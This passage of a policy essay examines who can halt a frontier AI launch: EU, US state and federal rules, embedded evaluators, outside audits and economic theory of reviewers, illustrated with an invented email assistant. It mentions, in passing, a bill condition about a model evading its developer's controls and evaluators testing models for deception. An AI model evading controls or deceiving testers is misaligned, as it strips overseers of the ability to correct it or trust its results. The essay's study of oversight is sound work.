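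The code also contains a duty to halt. A company that signs may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, its options include withholding, restricting or recalling the model. But the company judges this itself, using criteria it wrote. Independent external evaluators are also supposed to test the model, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

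Under the AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026. They matter more for stopping a model than anything in the code, because the Commission doesn't answer to the company and can act against a model that customers already use. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company.

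### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, and what internal governance ensures that these reviews happen. A company could meet both requirements with a framework in which the chief executive reads the reports and decides alone.

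Even so, the law can give a company's promises some legal force. If a framework commits the company to pausing when its safeguards fall short, and the company launches anyway, California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This may encourage companies to use phrases like "as appropriate", because a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The 30-day rule in OpenAI's governance framework matches this requirement.

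SB 53 gives reviewers some protection too. Companies may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks when they report a grave danger. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, with regular updates to officers and directors. NIST recommends this kind of appeal route. But the employee can't hold the release while somebody considers the complaint.

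New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes a law much like California's, with a shorter deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

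Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law. They require some separation between development and review, because a company can't use its own staff to meet the requirement. But several models may launch between audits. The auditor can then tell the board that those launch decisions were poor, which might improve the next one.

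### The government's rules for its own AI

The US government has set stricter rules for itself than for the companies. The Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies operate, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum covers high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, such as who receives a benefit.

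Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The assessment must include a review by someone in the agency who wasn't directly involved in developing the system, and an official must accept the remaining risk in writing. The memorandum gave agencies a year to put the required safeguards in place. An agency that can't do so must safely stop using the system.

This combines separation with a duty to halt that covers live systems. The weak point is that an agency's chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting the use of AI in the agency, can waive a requirement for a particular system. The officer must first find, in a written assessment, that meeting the requirement would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The agency has to track each waiver, report it to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary. A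 product owner at a private company who talks a reviewer out of an objection usually leaves no such record.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given such access to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests what frontier models can do. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

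OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
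|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced |

Such access makes it harder for a product team to control what reviewers see. An evaluator who shares the company's chat channels may find out that the re-test stopped at 500 attempts because of a conference, which an evaluator given only a finished model and a list of questions would probably miss. A narrow scope can again limit what reviewers see, because nobody may have thought to include the most useful thing to examine. Access also depends on what employees are willing to tell an outsider. This became an issue in October,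 when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved contact with METR.

Delaying a report gives a company time to remove trade secrets and can keep attackers from learning about an unfixed security flaw. But if the report criticises the safeguards on a model that launches in a week, a two-week delay means that customers read it after they have started using the model. OpenAI can only request a delay, so an evaluator could presumably refuse, though refusing may be uncomfortable for an organisation that wants OpenAI to renew its access.

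Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work permanently inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but less power. Bank examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to stop what it is doing, whereas METR's staff can only write a report and rely on its readers to act.

Both arrangements also exist because the companies wanted them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. Rubio-Licht (2026) describes the proposal in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* and quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who warned that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." Bogen wants a duty to fix the problems testers find and a clear statement of who is responsible for what. Otherwise, Bogen thinks,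 evaluation could become a checkbox exercise.

### The case for outside audits

The fullest argument for bringing in outsiders is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), which appeared before any of these arrangements. It proposes that independent experts verify what frontier developers claim about safety and security, and evaluate the developers' practices against relevant standards. The paper has more than forty authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. Some are from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now do this kind of work.

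Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot tell whether to trust a developer from what it publishes alone. Many of the important details are confidential for good reasons, and most readers couldn't interpret them anyway. Other industries deal with this by letting an auditor see the confidential material and publish a conclusion. They argue that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than food supply chains or companies' accounts.

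The proposed audits would cover the company as well as its models. Auditors would use training records, governance documents and staff interviews to examine internal deployment, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. This scope includes the governance-level audits that Gomez and colleagues describe, and is much wider than the accord's third layer, where the auditor assesses whether a company's chosen controls work as intended.

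Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception by it. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1 and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Auditors hired under the accord this December will therefore still have to take much of what the companies provide on trust, and they should state this in any report that finds no problems.

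Findings can also become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it, so under the proposal each finding lapses automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with automated monitoring and reviews after major releases. Under this scheme, adding a filter to the invented assistant would have cancelled the earlier test result, and auditors would have had to judge a clean result on 500 new attempts by itself.

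### Who pays and who chooses

One objection to outside audits is that the company usually pays for them, so an auditor who wants the contract next year has a reason to go easy this year. Researchers have run experiments in other fields to measure how strong this effect is. Brundage and colleagues accept the problem and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For now, they would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits, in either direction.

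A company that chooses its own auditor can also shop around for a lenient one. The accord names no auditors, as reported in Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), so it leaves that choice open. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to make it harder to shop for leniency. They also want an accreditation scheme and a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US listed companies. If that body could revoke accreditation, an auditor that went easy on a client would risk losing it.

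These safeguards would help, but their effect is limited because few organisations can test a frontier model well. If a company has only six suitable candidates and already knows them all, it has little need to shop for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality, but fast growth makes quality harder to maintain. The 31 December deadline for six large companies to hire an auditor won't make it easier to achieve both.

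### Whether publication can replace a veto

Brundage and colleagues rely on people other than the auditor to act on an audit. Insurers could refuse cover, governments could make audits a condition of buying AI, and investors could take their money elsewhere. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would see the full report, and the public would see a summary or a redacted version. One advantage of giving the auditor no veto is that it stays free to judge the launch decision later.

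This can work when a product's customers have a choice. If the invented company sold its assistant to businesses, and they had read in a published report that 500 attempts prove very little, some would have waited for the other 2,500. It works less well when few people can understand the finding, or when the buyers are not the people at risk. A business that buys a useful model doesn't suffer most of the harm if a stranger uses the same model to make a weapon.

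Publishing reports works least well as a check before a release and on models used inside the company. A redacted report published after a launch comes too late to stop it. An internally deployed model has no outside customers who could leave in response to a report, though its developers may depend on it more each week.

A company could get part of the benefit of a veto by promising not to launch until the auditor's report has been public for a fixed time. The chief executive could still launch without the auditor's approval, but only after the public had time to read any objections. SB 53 comes close to this by requiring a company to publish a report on a new frontier model before or at the same time as its release, which lets the company wait until launch day.

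Rubio-Licht would go further and require a company to fix or withhold any model that fails an evaluation. The test would then determine whether a model could be released, and the dispute would shift to what counts as a pass, as it did over the 500 attempts. Someone independent would have to set the pass mark, and that person or body would hold much of the power that the requirement was meant to give the evaluator.

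### A government power to block

The federal government's existing review of new models doesn't include the power to pause deployment. Under an order Trump signed in June 2026, developers may give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems during a 30-day review window. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

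A bill Anthropic drafted in October 2026 would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model, according to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quotes Politico's account of the conditions. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. The government could block a model's use as well as its release, so the power would cover models already deployed.

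Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, the strongest power on the ladder. Frontier developers would face mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

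David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes an industry that bends regulation to its own advantage. Big companies sometimes welcome rules because they can absorb compliance costs that would put a small rival out of business. But a power to block dangerous training would be an odd way to hold back newcomers, because it would fall first on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

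The objection is stronger against the details. Neely gives Anthropic credit for a test that a court can enforce, but observes that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet. Merchant is blunter and calls the October bill self-serving. The word "imminent" could matter more than the figure of 50 people. If a model might help a novice make a biological weapon but nobody has yet tried, the harm is foreseeable, but a company's lawyers would argue that it is not imminent until somebody tries.

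The government would also need evidence, most of which would be inside the company. An embedded evaluator might have it, but the terms of access would determine whether the evaluator could give it to the Commerce Department before a launch. A right to publish after redaction may be too slow. A power to block a launch therefore needs a reporting duty, or officials could learn about the danger too late to use that power.

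Government reviewers also report to someone. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is an independent division of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News in November 2026, described a recent request that the Center's officials report informally to a White House office. Trump had promised in September never to stifle AI's growth. Under Anthropic's October draft, a judge who answers to neither the company nor the White House would make the final decision, but only if the Commerce Department chose to bring the case.

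## What theory predicts about a reviewer who answers to the product owner

An honest, skilled reviewer inside the product team can still fail to stop a bad launch. Economists have worked out several reasons why, mostly by thinking about factories, building contractors and company divisions. But some of their results support keeping the reviewer in the team.

### How much risk the product owner will accept

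To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a product has a serious fault with probability *p*. Releasing it with the fault does 100 units of harm, and delaying it long enough to find and remove the fault does 4. Someone who bears all the harm in either case holds the release when the expected harm of releasing, 100*p*, is greater than 4, which happens when *p* is above 4%.

The product owner may bear only a fifth of the harm, because the rest falls on customers and strangers. If the owner still bears the whole cost of a delay, they compare an expected harm of 20*p* with a delay cost of 4, and hold the release only if *p*, the probability of harm, is above 20%. In general, the threshold is 4*d*/(100*h*), where *d* is the decider's share of the delay cost and *h* is their share of the harm.

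| Who decides (illustrative) | Share of harm | Share of delay cost | Holds the release when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who bears everything | All | All | 4% |
| Product owner with a launch date | One fifth | All | 20% |
| Owner who bears little of either cost | One fifth | One fifth | 4% |
| Reviewer who takes the blame for any fault | All | One fifth | 0.8% |

If *p* is 10%, the owner and the reviewer can agree completely about the risk and still disagree about whether to launch, so better testing won't settle the dispute. The last row shows how separation can also lead to bad decisions, since a reviewer who hardly notices the losses from delay will hold up products that ought to ship.

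These calculations assume that a delay always removes the fault. If a delay worked only half the time, someone who bore every cost would delay the release only if the chance of a fault were above 8%. Lawsuits, professional pride and fear for the company's name can raise the owner's share of the harm. They have less effect for the largest risks, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, and OpenAI's framework covers harms of hundreds of billions of dollars.

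### A reviewer with two jobs

The owner's incentives can also affect how thoroughly the reviewer looks for problems. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied people who divide their attention between work an employer can measure and work it can't. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't measure.

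In the model, the employer pays a wage of *β* + *αx*, where *x* is a noisy measure of performance and *α* is the reward per unit of *x*. The employee can move attention freely between tasks, so they will work on both only if a little more effort earns the same on either. Otherwise they would switch to the one that pays better. Extra effort on a task nobody can measure earns nothing, so an employer who wants both tasks done must set *α* to zero and pay a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do a certain amount of work without a bonus, so the employee still works for a flat wage.

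A reviewer in a product team can easily show that the tests finished before the launch meeting, but would find it much harder to show that they had thought carefully about attacks nobody had tried. If their bonus depended on launches, the reviewer of the email assistant would probably run the 500 attempts on time and spend little effort on inventing a new kind of attack, and they might not feel they had done anything wrong.

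In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer divides many small tasks between two equally able people. The employer does best by assigning each task to only one person and putting the tasks that are hardest to measure into one job. The person with the easily measured tasks gets stronger incentives. A company could therefore keep launch bonuses for its developers and give its reviewers none. It could also bar reviewers from launch work, because in the model, removing a competing task can substitute for rewarding performance that is hard to measure.

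This is a good argument for separate jobs, but it relies on the tasks being separable. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that output and quality often aren't. If developers write careless code to meet a deadline, a reviewer may catch some of the mistakes but can't make up for the lack of care. The argument is also weaker when one task makes the other easier, because rewarding one then encourages both. For example, engineers who build good tools for debugging the assistant can also use them to attack it.

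The argument also doesn't strictly require a separate reporting line. A reviewer with a flat salary and no launch duties could sit in the product team and meet the model's conditions, although in practice the product owner would still write the reviewer's appraisal.

### When the reviewer and the developer take the same side

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) considers a supervisor who may misreport. In one example, a worker makes parts and a production engineer checks a sample for faults. The factory's owner can't see the quality and relies on the engineer's report. An engineer on a flat salary has no reason to lie, and the owner can cut the worker's pay when the report is bad.

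Now suppose the worker can do the engineer a favour that the owner can't see. A bad report costs the worker money, so both gain if the engineer reports fewer faults and they share the savings. The flat salary no longer keeps the engineer honest, because it stays the same whatever the report contains, while the engineer gets the favour only for a good report. In the extreme case, the owner learns nothing from the engineer and would do better not to hire one.

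Tirole expects most such favours to be something other than money. In an AI company they might include credit for a successful launch or an easier working week. But if the reviewer answers to the product owner, the owner doesn't need hidden favours to influence the reviewer, because the owner openly decides the reviewer's pay and promotion. In Tirole's example, someone other than the worker pays the engineer.

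The engineer becomes useless only if the factory's owner has no other evidence of quality. When faults show up later, an employer can tie the supervisor's pay to them. That could work for an AI assistant that sends payments to the wrong people, since customers would complain within days. It would work badly for a rare catastrophe, because ten years without one might mean that the reviewer was careful or that the company was lucky. Tirole also mentions an exception for a supervisor who doesn't mind risk and takes all the gains and losses, but few reviewers could afford the losses from a frontier model.

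Tirole argues that long relationships help people form these coalitions, which may be why organisations hire consultants and move civil servants around. The risk of coalitions may also be why organisations use impersonal rules, which leave a supervisor less to trade. The invented company's limit of 1 in 1,000 was such a rule, but it didn't require a set number of attempts, so people at the launch meeting still had something to bargain over.

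Collusion can start before there is anything to misreport. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a side payment that persuades the supervisor to stop monitoring. An auditor would find this harder to detect than a false report, because a reviewer who stops after 500 attempts can still describe all 500 truthfully.

A separate department offers only partial protection. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of French public organisations, in which foremen usually sided with the employees they supervised, even though management relied on the foremen for information. A reviewer from the risk department who works beside the same developers for three years could easily side with them too.

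### Giving opposed causes to different people

A company could appoint one person to argue for the launch and another to argue against it, instead of looking for a neutral reviewer. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two opposing advocates, like the lawyers in a court case, can produce more information than a single impartial investigator.

The argument assumes that an employer can reward investigators only based on the decision that results from their work. Some evidence favours launching and some favours waiting. If both kinds turn up, they cancel out and the company keeps to its default plan. A single investigator who has found evidence for one side therefore has a reason to stop, because evidence for the other side would take the reward away. The employer also can't tell from a default decision whether the investigator found both kinds of evidence or neither. Two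 advocates, each rewarded when their own side wins, have a reason to keep searching.

*Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that pay for the evidence itself, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

The drawback is that advocates conceal whatever helps the other side. A court can tolerate this if the opposing lawyer has a fair chance of finding the evidence. In an AI company, the developers hold most of the evidence, so an advocate for delay would need direct access to the model and the test records. The scheme also needs a neutral judge, which rules out the product owner and probably a chief executive who wants the launch.

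### The right to decide and control over the decision

If the company moves the decision to someone senior, that person may still not control it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. One person can hold formal authority while another holds real authority, because the person with the right to decide often knows less.

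In their model, a boss and a subordinate investigate several possible projects. The boss learns how good they are with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed boss picks the project they like best. An uninformed boss approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because a blind choice would probably be worse. The boss's expected gain is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

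where *B* is the value of the boss's favourite project, *α* is the fraction of that value the boss can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of investigating.

Suppose the chief executive formally decides every launch but understands only one in ten well enough to form an independent view, while the product owner understands eight in ten. In practice, the chief executive then decides 10% of launches and the product owner decides 72% (0.9 × 0.8). In the other 18%, neither knows enough to go ahead.

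More work reduces the boss's share further, since someone who oversees many teams learns less about each. Urgency also reduces it. Aghion and Tirole show that when a product will soon be obsolete, the boss makes only a cursory check. They also suggest, without modelling it formally, that a subordinate whose project doesn't suit the boss might submit it late to avoid scrutiny, though this could arouse suspicion. The invented company's re-test finished just before the launch meeting, which would also have limited scrutiny, even if nobody had planned it.

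All this assumes that the boss prefers a mediocre project to no project. That is reasonable for many business decisions but not for a release that could do great harm. Aghion and Tirole address this case in a footnote. If one of the projects would lose money, and the subordinate can supply evidence that the boss can verify, the boss should approve nothing until the evidence rules that project out. In effect, this is a release gate at which the developers have to prove their case, and it fails if the product owner can offer only an assurance.

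They also consider a boss who lets work begin without approval and can stop it later at a cost. The boss steps in only when the loss exceeds that cost. If taking the assistant offline cost 30 instead of 4, in the invented units used earlier, even someone who bore all the harm would leave it running until the probability of a serious fault passed 30%. The power to withdraw a live system is therefore a poor substitute for requiring approval before release.

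### The case for keeping review inside development

A reviewer can't act on a fault that nobody mentions. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate may keep information from a boss who could use it to overrule them. Subordinates whose interests are far from the boss's share less than they would if they had the right to decide themselves, though those whose interests are close may share more. Developers who expect a reviewer to block their launch would, on this reasoning, explain as little as they can to the reviewer, but they might show the same awkward result to a colleague who has no veto.

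The advantage can be large. In another invented example, a reviewer inside the team finds 90% of serious faults and the product owner acts on 30% of the findings, so the review stops 27% of the faults. A separate reviewer has more standing, and the company acts on 90% of that reviewer's findings. The separate reviewer must find more than 30% of the faults to do better, because 90% of 30% is also 27%. If the product owner acted on 60% of the inside reviewer's findings, the separate reviewer would have to find more than 60% of the faults, which may be difficult for someone who sees only the finished product.

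These figures may understate the case for the inside reviewer, because a count of stopped releases misses every weakness the team fixes before the launch meeting. Separation may also achieve less than intended if reviewers and developers collude anyway. Mookherjee's (2006) survey of the theory, *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, finds that collusion typically widens the range of cases in which no arrangement does better than delegating decisions.

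False alarms count against the separate reviewer too. Suppose a company makes 5,000 releases, of which 100 have a serious fault, with the harm from a faulty release still counted as 100 and a delay as 4. The inside reviewer stops 27 of the faulty releases. A separate reviewer finds 40 and stops 36. Each of the nine extra stops gains 96 after subtracting the delay, for a total of 864. Needlessly delaying 216 more sound releases, only about 4% of them, would cancel that gain. False alarms also use up goodwill. If the company came to act on only 60% of the separate reviewer's findings, that reviewer would stop 24 faulty releases, fewer than the inside reviewer's 27.

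The case for separate review is stronger when the possible harm is much larger. If the harm from a fault were 1,000, the same nine extra stops would outweigh 2,200 needless delays. Someone could therefore reasonably want inside review for a minor feature and separate review for a model that might help a novice make a weapon.

The case for inside review is weakest where it assumes that the product owner ignores findings at random. An owner with a launch date has the most reason to ignore the findings that would take longest to fix, and these may include the most serious ones. In that case, stopping 27% of the faults would prevent less than 27% of the harm.

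Another part of Aghion and Tirole's model appears to favour inside review, because subordinates search less when the boss is more likely to overrule them. A reviewer with a veto might therefore discourage developers from looking for better safeguards. But Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and closer checking makes people behave better. A fixed limit on failed attacks is closer to ordinary monitoring. A veto seems more likely to discourage developers when the reviewer has no agreed standard and they can't guess what will pass.

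A company can also have one person look for faults and another decide whether to act on them. Inside testers could find 90% of the faults and report them to a separate decider who acts on 90% of the reports. This would stop 81% of the faults if every report reached the decider, and would beat the 27% as long as more than a third did. Tirole's collusion problem would then return when the tester decides what to report. It would help if reports went to the decider without passing through the product owner.

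### Whether a second reviewer helps

A company could also keep the inside reviewer and add a separate one. The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for this kind of duplication in a 1969 article. It opens with an airliner flight on which the rudder developed a problem and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau thought organisations should have the same kind of redundancy. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argued that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its errors.

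Probability supports Landau if the checkers are independent. For example, two checkers who each miss 20% of faults will together miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), because a fault gets through only if both miss it.

The political scientist Scott Sagan criticized this reasoning in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 2001 attacks, experts had urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear facilities, and Sagan argued that more guards might reduce security. One reason is common-mode error, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), an essay that takes up Sagan's argument, uses the hydraulics of the DC-10 airliner as an example. In 1989, debris from a burst tail engine disabled all three hydraulic systems on one of these aircraft. A backup can also create a new danger. Institutional Investor's *Fail-Safe Operations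 Failing to Be Safe* repeats Sagan's example of extra aircraft engines, each of which could explode.

Two AI reviewers who work from the same list of attacks share a weakness of this kind. If half of the faults each one misses are undetectable to both, together they miss about 11% of faults, rather than the 4% they would miss if their errors were independent. This is still better than one reviewer, but much worse than the company may think.

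Sagan's next reason is social shirking: people try less hard when they expect someone else to catch the problem. If two checkers relax and each misses 50% of problems, together they miss 25%, which is worse than one careful checker who misses 20%. Adding the second checker does net harm only if each checker's miss rate more than doubles, from 20% to above about 45%. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short formal paper, derives the same possible harm from free-riding. In its model, every new member makes the others work less, and the effect on reliability depends on how quickly the burden of monitoring falls as members reduce their effort.

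Sagan also describes overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take more risks. Developers might submit work with more faults because two teams will check it. In the example with independent and careful checkers, developers would have to submit five times as many faults to cancel the benefit of the second checker, which seems unlikely in most companies.

Landau's critics are right that people don't behave like aircraft parts. Earlier work took the behaviour of duplicated agencies as given, but Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models agents who choose how hard to work and whose goals may differ from their principal's. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error.

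None of this shows that a second checker usually does harm. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn accepted Sagan's concerns and added others, including damage to guards' belief that they are valued members of a team, but concluded that these arguments prove only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. More guards, in Bunn's view, could still help substantially.

For the invented reviewers, the answer depends on how much they relax. Working alone, the inside reviewer finds 90% of faults and stops 27%, while the separate one finds 40% and stops 36%. If they work independently and each keeps up that standard, together they stop about 53%. If the inside reviewer slips to finding 60% and the separate one to 25%, together they stop about 36%, so the company pays for two reviewers and gets about the same result as it would from the separate one alone at full effort.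 It could reduce that risk by having each reviewer record their findings before seeing the other's, which would make it easier to notice if one had stopped looking.

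## Measured effects of whom a checker answers to

Economists' models explain why a checker might go easy on whoever pays, but they don't give the size of the effect. To measure it, researchers need to know what an honest report would have contained, and for most products nobody collects that information independently. Factory pollution is an exception, because a second team can visit the same chimney a few days later and repeat the reading.

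### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and smoke. As safeguards, the court that created the system barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who file false reports.

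Nobody involved trusted the audits. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper set of measurements at a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system, conducted with the regulator. The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to the new system and 240 stayed under the old one.

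| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at whatever price it can get | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, rarely | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of the readings unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

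Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, where the auditors weren't expecting it. For airborne particles, those auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had put 73% of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. A plant in that range passes without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported a pass 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did.

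The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false passes continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more violations at the plants that hadn't hired it, so the improvement wasn't due to better auditors.

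About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The auditors had no power to stop a plant from operating. Their reports seem to have changed a plant's behaviour where the plant expected somebody else to act on them. This is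 encouraging for AI reviewers without a veto only if the person who has one is known to use it.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and the accuracy bonus together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. Repeat checks would be weak if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business.

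Two comparisons suggest that the accuracy bonus and the repeat checks each helped. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began, with no such jump at the other plants. Auditors under the old system reported more accurately if a college had recently repeated one of their readings. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else may have changed at the same time.

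An AI company could copy the repeat checks fairly easily. In the invented company, a separate team could rerun 100 of the 500 attacks without warning, which would expose a tester who had reported attacks that never took place, but not one who had used only easy attacks. The Gujarat auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants against limits set in advance, while much of an AI reviewer's skill lies in deciding what to look for.

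The trial also ran for only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might fade if the colleges began to collude with the auditors, as auditors had with plants. They estimate a total cost of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of perhaps $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

### Auditors who believed their own reports

An auditor who writes down a reading that nobody took knows it is false. In the argument over the email assistant, however, a reviewer could honestly think that 500 attempts were enough. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) studied this kind of judgement.

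In one experiment, 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms judged five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half were told that the company they were auditing had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%. The two groups' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by enough to rule out chance.

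The gap of eight percentage points is modest, but the auditors never met a client and had nothing to gain from a favourable answer. They also had reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice, and the title of the consent form mentioned auditor bias. However, the cases had no right answer, so part of the gap may have come from auditors being too harsh when they imagined working for the investor.

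In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same file about a company, which a panel of eight professors had valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the researchers their own valuations and earned extra money if these were close to the professors' figure.

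The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although both were now paid to be accurate. The agents knew that their role had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

The researchers also varied how the agents earned their fee. Some got a flat $9, some a share of their client's gains, and some the chance of future business. The type of fee made no clear difference to the private valuations, and agents on the flat fee also leaned towards their clients. On this evidence, the flat wage that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model recommends doesn't make an agent neutral after a morning spent helping one side. However, each combination of role and fee had only about nine agents, so the experiment could easily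 have missed a real effect of pay.

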